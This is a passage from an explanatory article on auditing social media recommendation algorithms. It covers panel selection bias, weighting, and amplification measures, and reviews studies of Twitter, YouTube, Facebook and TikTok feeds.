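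Inviting a million people instead of 10,000 would produce a panel of 13,000 with the same expected mean of 15.8. Doubling everyone's chance of joining, to 8 and 2 percent, wouldn't help either, because the covariance and the average chance of joining would both double. If both groups joined at 1 percent, the response rate would be very low but the expected error would be zero. A low response rate is therefore a warning, but the size of the error depends on how joining relates to the quantity being measured. The same panel could be badly wrong about election posts and about right on the share of ads with a missing label, if that share is the same for heavy and light users.

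### When weighting repairs the error

Weighting counts some participants more and others less, so that the panel's make-up matches the population's. In the example, heavy users are 31 percent of the panel and 10 percent of the population. A researcher who knows both numbers gives each heavy user a weight of 0.325 and everyone else a weight of 1.3. The weighted mean is 8.5, exactly the population mean.

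Weighting reduces precision because the estimate depends more on some participants than on others. With these weights, a sample of 130 people is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 108. The AmeriSpeak survey had 1,144 respondents and a design effect of 1.81, the factor by which weighting and the sample design inflate the variance. Its results were thus about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 632 people.

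The repair worked because the researcher knew who was a heavy user, knew how many heavy users the population contains, and could assume that within each group joining had nothing to do with exposure. Each of these conditions can fail:

- **The researcher weights on the wrong characteristic.** Suppose heavy users are equally common at every age. Weighting the panel by age then leaves the mean at 15.8. This is a serious problem for donation studies if, as Hase and Haim report, demographics say little about who takes part.
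- **Nobody knows the population share.** A census gives the number of people over 65, but not the number of heavy Facebook users. A good probability survey can supply an estimate, with errors of its own.
- **Selection continues inside the groups.** Suppose half of the heavy users see 60 posts and join at 6 percent, while the other half see 20 and join at 2 percent. The heavy users in the panel then average 50 posts instead of 40, and the weighted mean is 9.5.
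- **A group is missing altogether.** A browser study has no participants who use social media only on their phones. No weight can make up for them, unless their feeds happen to resemble those of people in the study.

The best preparation is to survey people before asking for their data. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends this and treats refusal as a missing-data problem. If the questionnaire records the things that explain who declines, the data are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same answers, donors and decliners do not differ systematically in the data requested. Weighting can then correct for refusals, but not if the reason for declining is still related to the missing data after accounting for the answers. The donated files alone cannot show which case applies, because checking would require data from the people who declined.

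### Gaps after people have joined

A participant may use devices that the researchers do not track. Bosch, in *Measuring Citizen’s Digital Behaviours Using Web Trackers and Data Donations*, gives the example of a person who goes online with an Android phone, a Windows laptop and an iOS tablet, using several browsers and networks. To see everything this person does online, a researcher would have to track every device, every browser or every network, or some combination of them.

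Tracking every device a participant uses rarely succeeds. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) examined commercial tracking panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy and found that more than 70 percent of participants had at least one device or browser that went untracked. In the paper's simulations, these gaps often substantially biased estimates of how much online media people saw. Suppose Ines reads the local newspaper for 5 minutes on her laptop and 10 on her phone, while Paul reads it for 8 minutes on his laptop. If only their laptops were tracked, Paul would appear to read more than Ines, although he reads less.

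Weighting by age or education would do little about this, because Bosch Jover and colleagues found that the gaps depended mainly on the number and type of devices, and less on personal characteristics. In its summary of the study, the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science suggests comparing tracked behaviour with survey answers, encouraging participants to install the tracker on all their devices and browsers, and adjusting statistically for what is still missing. Installed trackers can also stop running, because many phones shut down background apps, including the National Internet Observatory's, to save battery. The resulting gap in the data may look like a day when the participant didn't use the phone.

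Participants also drop out. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge kept 9,386 of the 17,095 users who installed its extension, and a study of Instacart prices could use 193 of its 437 submissions. Attrition can create a false trend. If half of the 40 heavy users in the earlier example quit and nobody else does, the panel's mean falls from 15.8 to 11.4 posts, although no one's feed has changed. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only people who stayed throughout, but those people may be unusual too. In the German donation study, the share of participants aged 18 to 27 fell from 34 to 24 percent between the waves.

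Those who stay may change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. *How we browse* (2021) looked for this reactivity. The researchers recruited adults with flyers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, helped them install a tracking extension in person, and recorded their browsing for 14 days. Everyone had consented, so there was no unobserved group for comparison. The researchers assumed that participants would gradually forget the extension, so they looked for changes over the two weeks. They found none in the amount of browsing or the kinds of sites visited. This is weak evidence against reactivity, because participants who were equally cautious throughout would produce the same result.

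Researchers can sometimes detect reactivity. The GESIS browser plug-in has a private mode that hides the address and content of a visit but still logs that it took place, so researchers can count how often people hide something. The Observatory does not record private browser windows, so any activity that participants move there is missing from its data. Donated exports largely avoid reactivity because they cover a period before the invitation, although donors can still delete entries afterwards. When a study records a personalized feed live, reactivity can affect both what participants watch and what the platform shows them. If Paul stops watching conspiracy videos during the study, the platform may also stop recommending them to him.

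### Millions of posts, hundreds of people

If 500 people each contribute 1,000 posts from their feeds, the researcher has half a million posts, but those from the same feed resemble each other. After seeing 200 posts from one participant's feed, a researcher can guess fairly well how political the next 200 will be, and so learns less from them than from 200 posts shown to someone new.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For *n* people with *m* posts each, it is

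n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the within-person correlation, a measure of how alike two posts from the same feed are compared with two posts from different feeds. With ρ = 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, and 500,000 posts are worth about 9,800 independent ones.

Recording each person for longer barely increases the effective sample. With 2,000 posts per person, it rises only to about 9,900, and it can never exceed 500 / 0.05 = 10,000. Recruiting another 500 people with 1,000 posts each would double the effective sample to about 19,600. The correlation also differs from topic to topic. If ρ were 0.3, which is plausible for a subject that some people follow closely and others avoid, the original half a million posts would give an effective sample of fewer than 1,700.

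For some questions, only the number of people matters. A comparison of Democrats' and Republicans' feeds in Georgia would still rest on Citizen Browser's 53 panelists, even with a million posts from each. A large effective sample also makes an estimate more precise without correcting selection bias. In the earlier example, the estimate would converge on 15.8.

### What a skewed panel can establish

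Any claim about how common something is needs a representative sample, or weights good enough to replace one. "Users see 16 election posts a week" and "one in five adults saw this false story" are claims of this kind.

One well-documented case is enough to show that something happens. If a platform announces that it has banned a group, and a panelist's feed still shows the group's posts a month later, the ban is incomplete, whoever the panelist is. Angwin had this use in mind for Citizen Browser. She said that Facebook kept issuing press releases about what it would remove and that nobody was checking. A skewed panel can even help with such work, because researchers can recruit the people most likely to run into the problem.

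It is much harder to show that something does not happen than to show that it does. ProPublica's volunteers saw almost no conservative ads, although Facebook carried them. Even with a perfect random sample, if none of 1,000 users sees an item, the usual 95 percent confidence bound still allows for up to 0.3 percent of all users seeing it. Facebook had 2.7 billion users in early 2021, by Angwin's figure, so that would be about 8 million people.

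A comparison between groups in a panel may be valid even if the panel doesn't represent all users, as long as recruitment skewed the groups in similar ways. Suppose women in a panel see fewer job advertisements than men. If heavy users are overrepresented equally in both groups, the comparison may still be valid even though both averages are wrong. But if the men joined because they were looking for work and the women joined for the payment, the gap could come entirely from recruitment.

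## How can an algorithm's effect be told apart from a user's own choices?

Even a perfectly representative panel wouldn't show why a feed looks the way it does. Suppose left-wing pages supply half of the political posts in Ines's Facebook feed and a tenth of those in Paul's. Ines may follow more left-wing pages. She may have clicked on more left-wing posts last year, so Facebook's models now predict that she will click on the next one. Or the ranking may favour left-wing posts for everybody, in which case Paul's feed would lean even further right without it. Any of these explanations could produce the same two feeds, so a skewed feed isn't enough to show that the algorithm is skewed.

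A user's tastes affect both the data a system works with and what the user ends up seeing, a problem statisticians call confounding. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a visitor to Amazon who looks at winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. Studies that counted such clicks credited recommendations with roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity. But someone buying gloves in winter might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation did not cause the visit to the hat's page.

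On a feed, choices and recommendations also shape each other. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how past preferences determine what a system recommends, and how what people watch as a result changes their later preferences. Ines may follow a left-wing page because Facebook once suggested it, so nobody can split her feed into a part she chose and a part the algorithm chose.

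Researchers can still estimate what would change if one thing changed and the rest stayed fixed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, define the algorithm's contribution as the change in what people see under one algorithm compared with another, holding user behaviour constant. From the user's side, five baselines are available, and each answers a different question:

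| Baseline for Ines's feed or search results | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Everything that the accounts she follows posted | How far the display departs from giving every post an equal chance, whatever the reason |
| Her own chronological feed | What changes if she switches views today and keeps the same follows |
| A logged-out window on her laptop | The effect of using her account, including the effect of being logged in at all |
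| Other people's results for the same request at the same moment | How much the results depend on who is asking, plus noise |
| A bot with her history that then follows only recommendations | How what she went on to watch differs from what the recommendations alone would have led to |

### Everything that followed accounts posted

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, compared what Twitter (now X) displayed to volunteers with what their "friends", the accounts they followed, had published. The formula adapts one that Huszár and colleagues had used inside Twitter. For a group of friends, it is

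amplification = (share of the group's posts displayed) / (share of all friends' posts displayed) − 1

Suppose Ines's friends publish 1,000 posts in two weeks and 100 of them, or 10 percent, appear on her screen. Her left-wing friends wrote 200 of the 1,000, and 30 of those, or 15 percent, appear. The amplification of left-wing friends is 15/10 − 1 = 0.5, or +50 percent. A value of zero would mean that their posts appeared at the same rate as her friends' posts overall.

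The remaining friends published 800 posts, of which 70 (8.75 percent) appeared, for an amplification of −12.5 percent. A gain for some friends always comes with a loss for others, because the formula measures only how the system divided the displayed posts among them. The result would be the same if Twitter had shown Ines twice as many posts from everyone.

For the same reason, the formula tolerates missing observations if they go missing evenly. If the extension fails to record half of all displayed posts, the group's 30 become 15 and the total of 100 becomes 50. The two rates fall to 7.5 and 5 percent, and the amplification is still +50 percent. But suppose the fault affects only the left-wing friends, perhaps because they post videos that the extension cannot read. It then records 15 of their posts and all 70 of the others, so the rates are 7.5 and 8.5 percent and the amplification comes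 out at −12 percent. In general:

measured ratio = true ratio × (share of the group's displayed posts recorded) / (share of all displayed posts recorded)

In the example, that is 1.5 × 0.5 / 0.85, or about 0.88. The same error arises even when the software works correctly if Ines reads her political friends' posts on her phone and everyone else's on the laptop that the researchers can observe.

### What the formula showed on Twitter

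Bouchaud and colleagues recruited French volunteers through newspaper articles, radio programmes and advertisements on Twitter. Participants installed Horus, a desktop browser extension that recorded their feeds, and in return received a report on the political diversity of their friends and feed. The main analysis covers 463 people who were active between 3 March and 6 April 2023. They followed an average of 682 accounts.

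To count what friends had published, the researchers queried Twitter's API for the 42,000 accounts that at least two participants followed. These accounts made up 62 percent of the average participant's friends but wrote 90 percent of the friends' posts that appeared on screen. The researchers found that the accounts they left out were similar to these in followers, activity and politics. They excluded retweets because a retweet has two authors.

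| Participants | Friends who wrote the posts | Amplification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fewer than 576 followers | +97.5% | +34.7 to +182.7 |
| All | More than 110,000 followers | −9.8% | −16.9 to −2.9 |
| All | Fewer than 1.4 tweets a week | +162.4% | +45.5 to +318.7 |
| Far left (51) | Far left | +21.8% | +5.0 to +42.6 |
| Far left (51) | Right | −11.2% | −32.8 to +12.4 |
| Left and centre-left (92) | Same leaning | +21.1% | +10.6 to +32.6 |
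| Left and centre-left (92) | Right | −31.4% | −45.7 to −19.9 |
| Centre-right (33) | Same leaning | −23.8% | −43.9 to −2.6 |
| Centre-right (33) | Further right | +88.0% | +31.3 to +168.0 |

Posts from small accounts appeared about twice as often as expected from their number. Participants on the left saw more of the friends who agreed with them, while those on the centre-right saw less of such friends and more of people further right. The centre-right result is based on 33 people. The audit had too few far-right participants to report results for them, so it cannot show whether Twitter treated the far right and the far left alike.

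Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter may have boosted small accounts to keep feeds varied. It is also possible that small accounts often belong to people the participants know, whose posts they like more often. The formula gives +97.5 percent either way, because it only measures how far the feed departs from giving every post an equal chance. The times when participants open Twitter also matter. Three quarters of the displayed posts were less than 12 hours old, so Ines may miss what a friend posts while she is asleep, even if the ranking does not demote it.

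Over a separate period in January and February 2023, the share of insulting, threatening or obscene posts was 48.7 percent higher in the feed than among the posts friends had published. The wording of these posts was fixed before Twitter ranked them, so the ranking cannot have caused it. The study also found an amplification of −88.1 percent for posts without likes, but this result is harder to interpret because the study counted likes weeks after publication. A post that Twitter shows to few people has little chance of getting a like, so the lack of likes may be a result of low display as well as a cause of it.

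About 37 percent of the feed came from accounts that participants did not follow. The study did not calculate amplification for these posts because there was no natural pool to compare them with. It could only report, for example, that far-right tweets were 4.2 times as common among the posts far-left participants saw from these accounts as among posts from accounts they followed. People on the far left presumably follow few far-right accounts, so a random sample of French Twitter might also have contained a higher share of far-right tweets than the posts from accounts they followed.

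### The same user's chronological feed

A chronological feed provides a baseline for one person without a separate count of what friends published. When Ines opens the ranked view and then the chronological one, her age, follows and past clicks are the same in both. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses this paired comparison on X. It also notes that the ranked "For You" feed draws on accounts the user does not follow, while the chronological "Following" feed does not. Differences between the feeds therefore reflect both the order of posts and the larger pool. Researchers can remove the effect of the larger pool by comparing only posts from followed accounts, but this leaves out the recommendations that users did least to choose.

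A chronological feed favours frequent posters, so a group can appear to lose from ranking just because it posts a lot. *Auditing the audits*, a 2024 simulation, shows that the result also depends on how a study groups users. The researchers trained a model on data from Horus volunteers to predict likes and retweets. They then built feeds for 6,363 French Twitter accounts over 15 days, once ranked by predicted engagement and once in chronological order. Because they had written the ranking, they knew it had no rule about political parties.

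When the researchers split users by their politics, they found that the engagement ranking mostly showed people more tweets from their own side than the chronological order did. Far-left users, for instance, saw 42.2 percent more tweets from Communist members of parliament and 30.8 percent fewer from the centrist governing party. But they also saw more from some far-right members, who shared their hostility to elites. Across all users, the ranking showed tweets from far-right members 69.6 percent more often, and an auditor who saw only this figure could easily conclude that the algorithm simply favoured the far right.

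A ranking can amplify a party's tweets by one measure and reduce them by another, with both measures correct. Among far-left users, tweets from the left-wing party La France Insoumise appeared 34.4 percent more often under the engagement ranking, but 9.7 percent fewer users saw at least one of them, because the ranking concentrated the tweets on fewer people.

Splitting users by politics is difficult on a real platform because researchers often infer a person's politics from what that person likes and follows, and the platform ranks posts by the same signals. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* points out that the grouping and the outcome then partly reflect the same behavior. A finding that "left-wing users see left-wing posts" may mean little more than that people who click on left-wing posts get more of them. Bouchaud and colleagues reduced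 this problem by also asking participants about their politics.

Comparing two views today also captures only a short-term effect. If everyone switched to a chronological feed, publishers would soon post more often, and users would change whom they follow. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani report that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt.

### Logged-out windows and simultaneous requests

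For search engines and YouTube, a researcher can open a logged-out or incognito window next to the participant's usual one, as the TubeCapture extension did for YouTube searches. Both windows use the same computer and internet connection at the same moment, so differences between them come mainly from the account. Anything the site infers from the connection, such as the user's town, affects both windows and so doesn't explain the differences. This comparison isn't possible for a feed that requires a login, such as Ines's Facebook feed.

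Being logged in may itself change the results, so a difference between a logged-in window and a logged-out one isn't necessarily the effect of the participant's history. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, tested this in 2012 and 2013 with accounts they had created. They varied the accounts' age, gender, browser and search history, among other things. Only being logged in and the location of the IP address changed the results measurably. An auditor comparing the two windows at that time would have found a difference and might have wrongly attributed it to past searches.

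Another approach is to have many people make the same request at once, as an extension that runs scheduled searches can do. Their results may still differ because of their locations, settings and histories, or because of noise, meaning differences that have nothing to do with who is asking. Hannák and colleagues list several reasons why two identical searches may return different pages:

- The search engine updates its index between the two searches.
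- Two data centres answer them, and their copies of the index don't match.
- The company is running an A/B test, in which it alters the results for some users to see what they click.
- An earlier search carries over. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters also returned results about its shops in Hawaii. On Google the effect disappeared after ten minutes.

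To reduce noise, the researchers ran matching searches at the same second, sent them to a fixed server address and waited 11 minutes before the next search. They measured the remaining noise by running duplicate searches. In their test of real users, 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts each made 80 searches. Whenever a participant searched, two fresh accounts made the same search in parallel. The researchers had set up the fresh accounts identically, so any difference between their results had to be noise.

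Hannák and colleagues used the rate at which the two fresh accounts' results differed as the noise floor, and subtracted it from the rate at which participants' results differed from a fresh account's. The remaining difference, averaged over all positions on the page, was 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. When they inspected the Google results, most of the personalization they found concerned location, such as different branches of a shop. They warned that such figures might hold only briefly, but the method is still in use.

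Subtracting the noise rate from the measured difference slightly understates personalization, because some results change for both reasons but count only once. Suppose noise changes 10 percent of results and personalization independently changes 20 percent. The overlap is 2 percent, so the participant's page differs from the control's at 28 percent of positions. Subtracting 10 leaves 18 percent instead of 20. Dividing that 18 percent by 0.9, the share of results that noise didn't change, gives the correct 20 percent.

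The noise floor also applies only to the measure and setting researchers used to estimate it. In a pilot test by Hannák and colleagues, two identical browsers received almost the same set of Google results, but the order varied noticeably. A study of order therefore needs a higher floor than a study of which results appear. Platforms also add variety to feeds on purpose. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) used 11 control scenarios in which two identical users did nothing in particular, and compared each experiment only with a control of the same length.

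An audit can measure its noise floor carefully and still miss that its treatment was never delivered. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies three years later and found that the situation had changed considerably. The accounts' GDPR exports suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of the puppets' actions. If a puppet likes a hundred videos and its feed stays the same, the reason may be that likes don't affect anyone's feed, or that TikTok disregarded this puppet's likes.

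### A bot that takes over from a real user

To find out how recommendations affect someone with a particular history, researchers need several accounts with that history. There is some evidence that they can clone an account convincingly. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers made four clones of a TikTok account personalized toward cooking videos and fetched the next 200 videos for each without sending any signal that the videos had been watched. The clones received far more cooking videos than fresh accounts did, and their feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

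In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used such copies to examine the claim that YouTube leads people to extreme political videos. Earlier studies had found that bots that blindly followed recommendations received politically biased videos, which suggested that the algorithm was responsible. But panel studies had found that people who watched radical videos also visited similar sites elsewhere, so viewers may have been following their own preferences. Neither kind of study could separate the two explanations, because the bots had no real user to compare with and the panels did not record what YouTube had recommended.

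The study combined the two:

1. The researchers took viewing histories from 2021 and 2022 from a commercial panel of 87,988 Americans, and selected 125 sequences of 120 videos each. They chose 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched far-right news, who were rare in the panel.
2. For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same information about all four.
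3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's actual next 60 videos.
4. The other three stopped imitating the person. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 there, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
5. The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel and subtracted the score of the recommendation-following bot from that of the control.

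The difference was small for centrist viewers, but for far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos than the person had. In a regression, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation among videos is 0.08. Each additional far-right video among the person's first 60 widened the gap by about 0.002 to 0.003, so a person who had watched 30 of them would have a gap of roughly one standard deviation.

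In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90 videos, and they faded more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in early 2023 pushed passive viewers towards the far right. It is weaker evidence about active viewers. If one video in 30 is extreme, a bot that picks at random will usually miss it, while a person looking for it will click on it, and YouTube will still have supplied it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the bots "preference", but the control bot replays what a real person watched on YouTube, including any videos that recommendations had led that person to. If years of recommendations had helped form the person's taste for far-right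 videos, this design would count that taste as the person's own preference.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also describe the study's practical limits. The histories come from desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. All videos from a channel received the same score. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content. Nobody outside the company can rerun the older version, so the results cannot refute claims about its effects.

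### Other people's choices

Researchers control a bot's clicks, but a recommender also learns from millions of other users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism of automated audits, which is that what looks like an effect of the algorithm may be an average of its users' preferences. If Republicans on TikTok share and rewatch political videos more than Democrats do, two bots that differ only in party could receive different numbers of political videos.

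Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 runs with sock puppets for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Most of the puppets first watched up to 400 videos aligned with one party. Republican puppets then received about 11.5 percent more videos favourable to their side than Democratic puppets did. To test whether popularity could explain the gap, the researchers built 48 models of a feed driven only by public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The real gap was substantially larger than these models predicted.

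The models make popularity on those public measures an unlikely explanation for the gap, but TikTok also has signals that outsiders cannot see, such as how long each viewer watched. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated how strong an unobserved signal would have to be to explain the whole gap. They could not determine whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or some other factor caused it.

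## What have panels found about social media and video feeds?

The most studied claim about feeds is that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole", from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, gathered 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to problematic content such as extremism, conspiracy theories and videos unsafe for children. Fourteen found that they do, two found that they don't, and seven had mixed results. Only four of the 23 allowed for personalization by giving their accounts a search and watch history. The others could show that a path to extreme videos existed, but not whether YouTube offered it to a particular kind of user or whether anyone followed it.

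### What YouTube offered to simulated users

In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 sock puppets political watch histories. Each puppet watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five categories ranging from "very left" to "very right". It then recorded its YouTube homepage, opened a video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row, as autoplay would.

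The researchers measured a video's political slant by counting how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures the people who tweeted it followed. The slant is (R − L) / (R + L), which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

The homepage mostly matched the puppet's history. The first recommendation was a very-left video for 58.0 percent of the very-left puppets, and a very-right one for 65.5 percent of the very-right puppets. Following the recommendations made little difference to how extreme the videos were. Among very-right puppets, the average slant of the very-right videos they watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79 over 20 steps.

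Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 problematic channels, including conspiracy, QAnon and white nationalist ones. These channels made up 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, but 36.1 percent of the puppets received at least one such recommendation. The chance of seeing one grows as a viewer keeps accepting recommendations. If the chance were 2 percent at every step, about a third of viewers would be recommended a problematic channel within 20 steps, but only 6 percent of those who stopped after three.

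The study also found signs of a tilt to the right. About thirty puppets watched equal numbers of very left and very right videos, plus some from the centre, but their homepages leaned heavily right.

### What people watched and how they got there

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) used desktop browsing histories from 2016 to 2019 for 309,813 Americans in a panel run by the market research company Nielsen. The histories show which page a person visited before a video, so the researchers could work out whether people had arrived from another video or from elsewhere on the web. They could not see what YouTube had recommended or which channels people subscribed to.

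*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) used a browser extension to save a copy of every YouTube video page that participants opened, including the recommendations and the state of the "subscribe" button. The 1,181 participants came from a YouGov survey and took part between July and December 2020. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people with high racial resentment or hostile sexism, then weighted the sample to resemble American adults.

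The researchers sorted political channels into "alternative" ones, which roughly match the "anti-woke" channels of the earlier study, and "extremist" ones, which roughly match its far-right channels. During the study, 15.4 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6.1 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel. Older reviews quote higher figures from a preliminary report.

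About 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. In a sample of 1,181, that is roughly seven people, so the study can establish that the audience is small but provides little evidence about its typical member. People who had subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 92.9 percent of views of alternative channels, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 84.7 percent.

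Chen and colleagues then defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and counted how many video visits were left as they added each one:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
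| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

If Paul clicks from a cooking video to a recommended white nationalist video and doesn't subscribe to any similar channels, the visit meets all four conditions. It would fail the third if he already subscribed to the channel, even if a recommendation first led him there years earlier. People who were drawn in by YouTube's algorithm before the 2019 changes may have subscribed by 2020, so their visits would not count. This is one reason the researchers call their figures a lower bound.

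Links and searches outside YouTube led to 52.4 percent of the views of alternative videos and 46.6 percent of the views of extremist ones, compared with 41.7 percent for mainstream news channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had found 36 to 41 percent for the two more radical categories, but did not count search engines.

### Why the rabbit-hole studies disagree

The number of extreme videos that people watch because of recommendations depends on how many such recommendations YouTube shows them and what share they follow. Haroon and colleagues measured the first and fixed the second at 100 percent. Chen and colleagues measured both in ordinary use. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could see only what people watched.

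The viewers also had different histories. The puppets had watched only very right political videos, unlike most of Chen's participants, for whom alternative and extremist channels together made up about 3.5 percent of views. YouTube rarely recommended such channels next to other videos. But 47.9 percent of the recommendations next to an alternative video were for another alternative video, and 41.1 percent of those next to an extremist video were for another extremist one. The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, partly because Haroon's list of problematic channels is broader and includes some socialist ones. Still, both are consistent with a system that rarely introduces people to extreme channels but readily recommends more to those who already watch them.

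The experiment with counterfactual bots supports the same conclusion for early 2023. As Liu and colleagues note, none of these studies can rule out that recommendations helped lead viewers to such channels in the first place. The evidence is also weaker for YouTube as people use it now. All three panel and bot studies of real histories used data from desktop viewers, who usually choose the next video themselves. YouTube Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos, gives viewers much less choice, so the finding that people mostly seek out extreme videos may not apply there.

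### Reported regrets and Facebook's promises

Mozilla's RegretsReporter extension let YouTube viewers flag videos they wished they hadn't watched. The first report, *YouTube Regrets* (2021), used 3,362 flags from 1,662 volunteers in 91 countries. YouTube had recommended 71 percent of the flagged videos. Chen and colleagues cite YouTube as saying that recommendations account for 70 percent of watch time, so volunteers who flagged videos at random might have produced a similar figure.

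Volunteers were 40 percent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. Some of this gap may arise because viewers are more willing to complain about a video YouTube suggested than about one they looked up themselves.

Volunteers' reports are good evidence that YouTube recommended particular videos. YouTube later removed nearly 200 of the reported videos, some for breaking its own rules. The reports can't show how often a typical viewer sees such videos, because the volunteers chose both to join and which videos to flag. Mozilla's later randomized test of YouTube's controls avoided part of this problem by comparing volunteers with one another.

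The Markup's Citizen Browser captured its panelists' pages automatically, so panelists didn't have to decide what to report. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook said it would stop recommending political groups. In January 2021 The Markup reported that panelists had still received such recommendations in December, a finding that doesn't depend on the panel being representative.

After Facebook lifted its ban on political advertising in Georgia ahead of the January 2021 Senate runoffs, The Markup found that partisan content was replacing mainstream news in panelists' feeds. This finding about how much feeds changed depends heavily on its sample, which was about 53 people. Campaigns also publish more as an election approaches, so some of the change might have happened without Facebook's decision.

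Both projects describe platforms as they were in 2020 and 2021. They remain useful as documented cases, but not as evidence of what YouTube or Facebook recommends today.

### Engagement ranking made Twitter angrier

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether Twitter users wanted the posts they received. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A Chrome extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

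The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. An effect of 0.5 means the two feeds' averages differ by half a standard deviation.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
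| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

In the last two rows, readers slightly preferred the engagement feed overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's internal experiments, so time spent was a poor guide to whether users wanted the political posts they received.

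Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from each person's ten best-rated tweets. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make a feed calmer and more one-sided. But the researchers chose from only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with more posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that readers would accept.

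The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and people rating 20 tweets in a survey are not scrolling as they normally would. But Bouchaud and colleagues, using different methods and French volunteers, also found more toxic posts in the ranked feed in early 2023. Their agreement is fairly convincing evidence for the direction of the effect in that period. Ranking by predicted engagement may well still favour angry posts on X, but it has released new ranking code since then, so the 2023 effect sizes don't measure the current feed.

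### Time spent on TikTok

Most of the newer panel evidence concerns TikTok, whose exported watch history comes closest to a record of exposure.

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, an early study, covers 9.2 million video views by 347 people between July 2020 and February 2022. The median donor watched about 90 videos a day, in 27 minutes. Donors left 55 percent of videos before the end, and this share hardly changed as TikTok gathered more data about them. Following more accounts also seemed to have little effect on what donors watched. The average donor followed 40 accounts on the first day of their recorded history and 350 after 120 days, but videos from followed accounts stayed at around 10 percent of views.

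Daily viewing roughly doubled, from 107 videos on the first day to over 200 after 80 days. The rise persisted among people with at least 120 active days. However, everyone in the study was still using TikTok when they donated their data. The figures therefore exclude people who had tried the app and given it up, and probably overstate how much a new user's viewing will grow. Just over half the donors were in Africa, although the researchers had aimed their Facebook advertisements at Americans.

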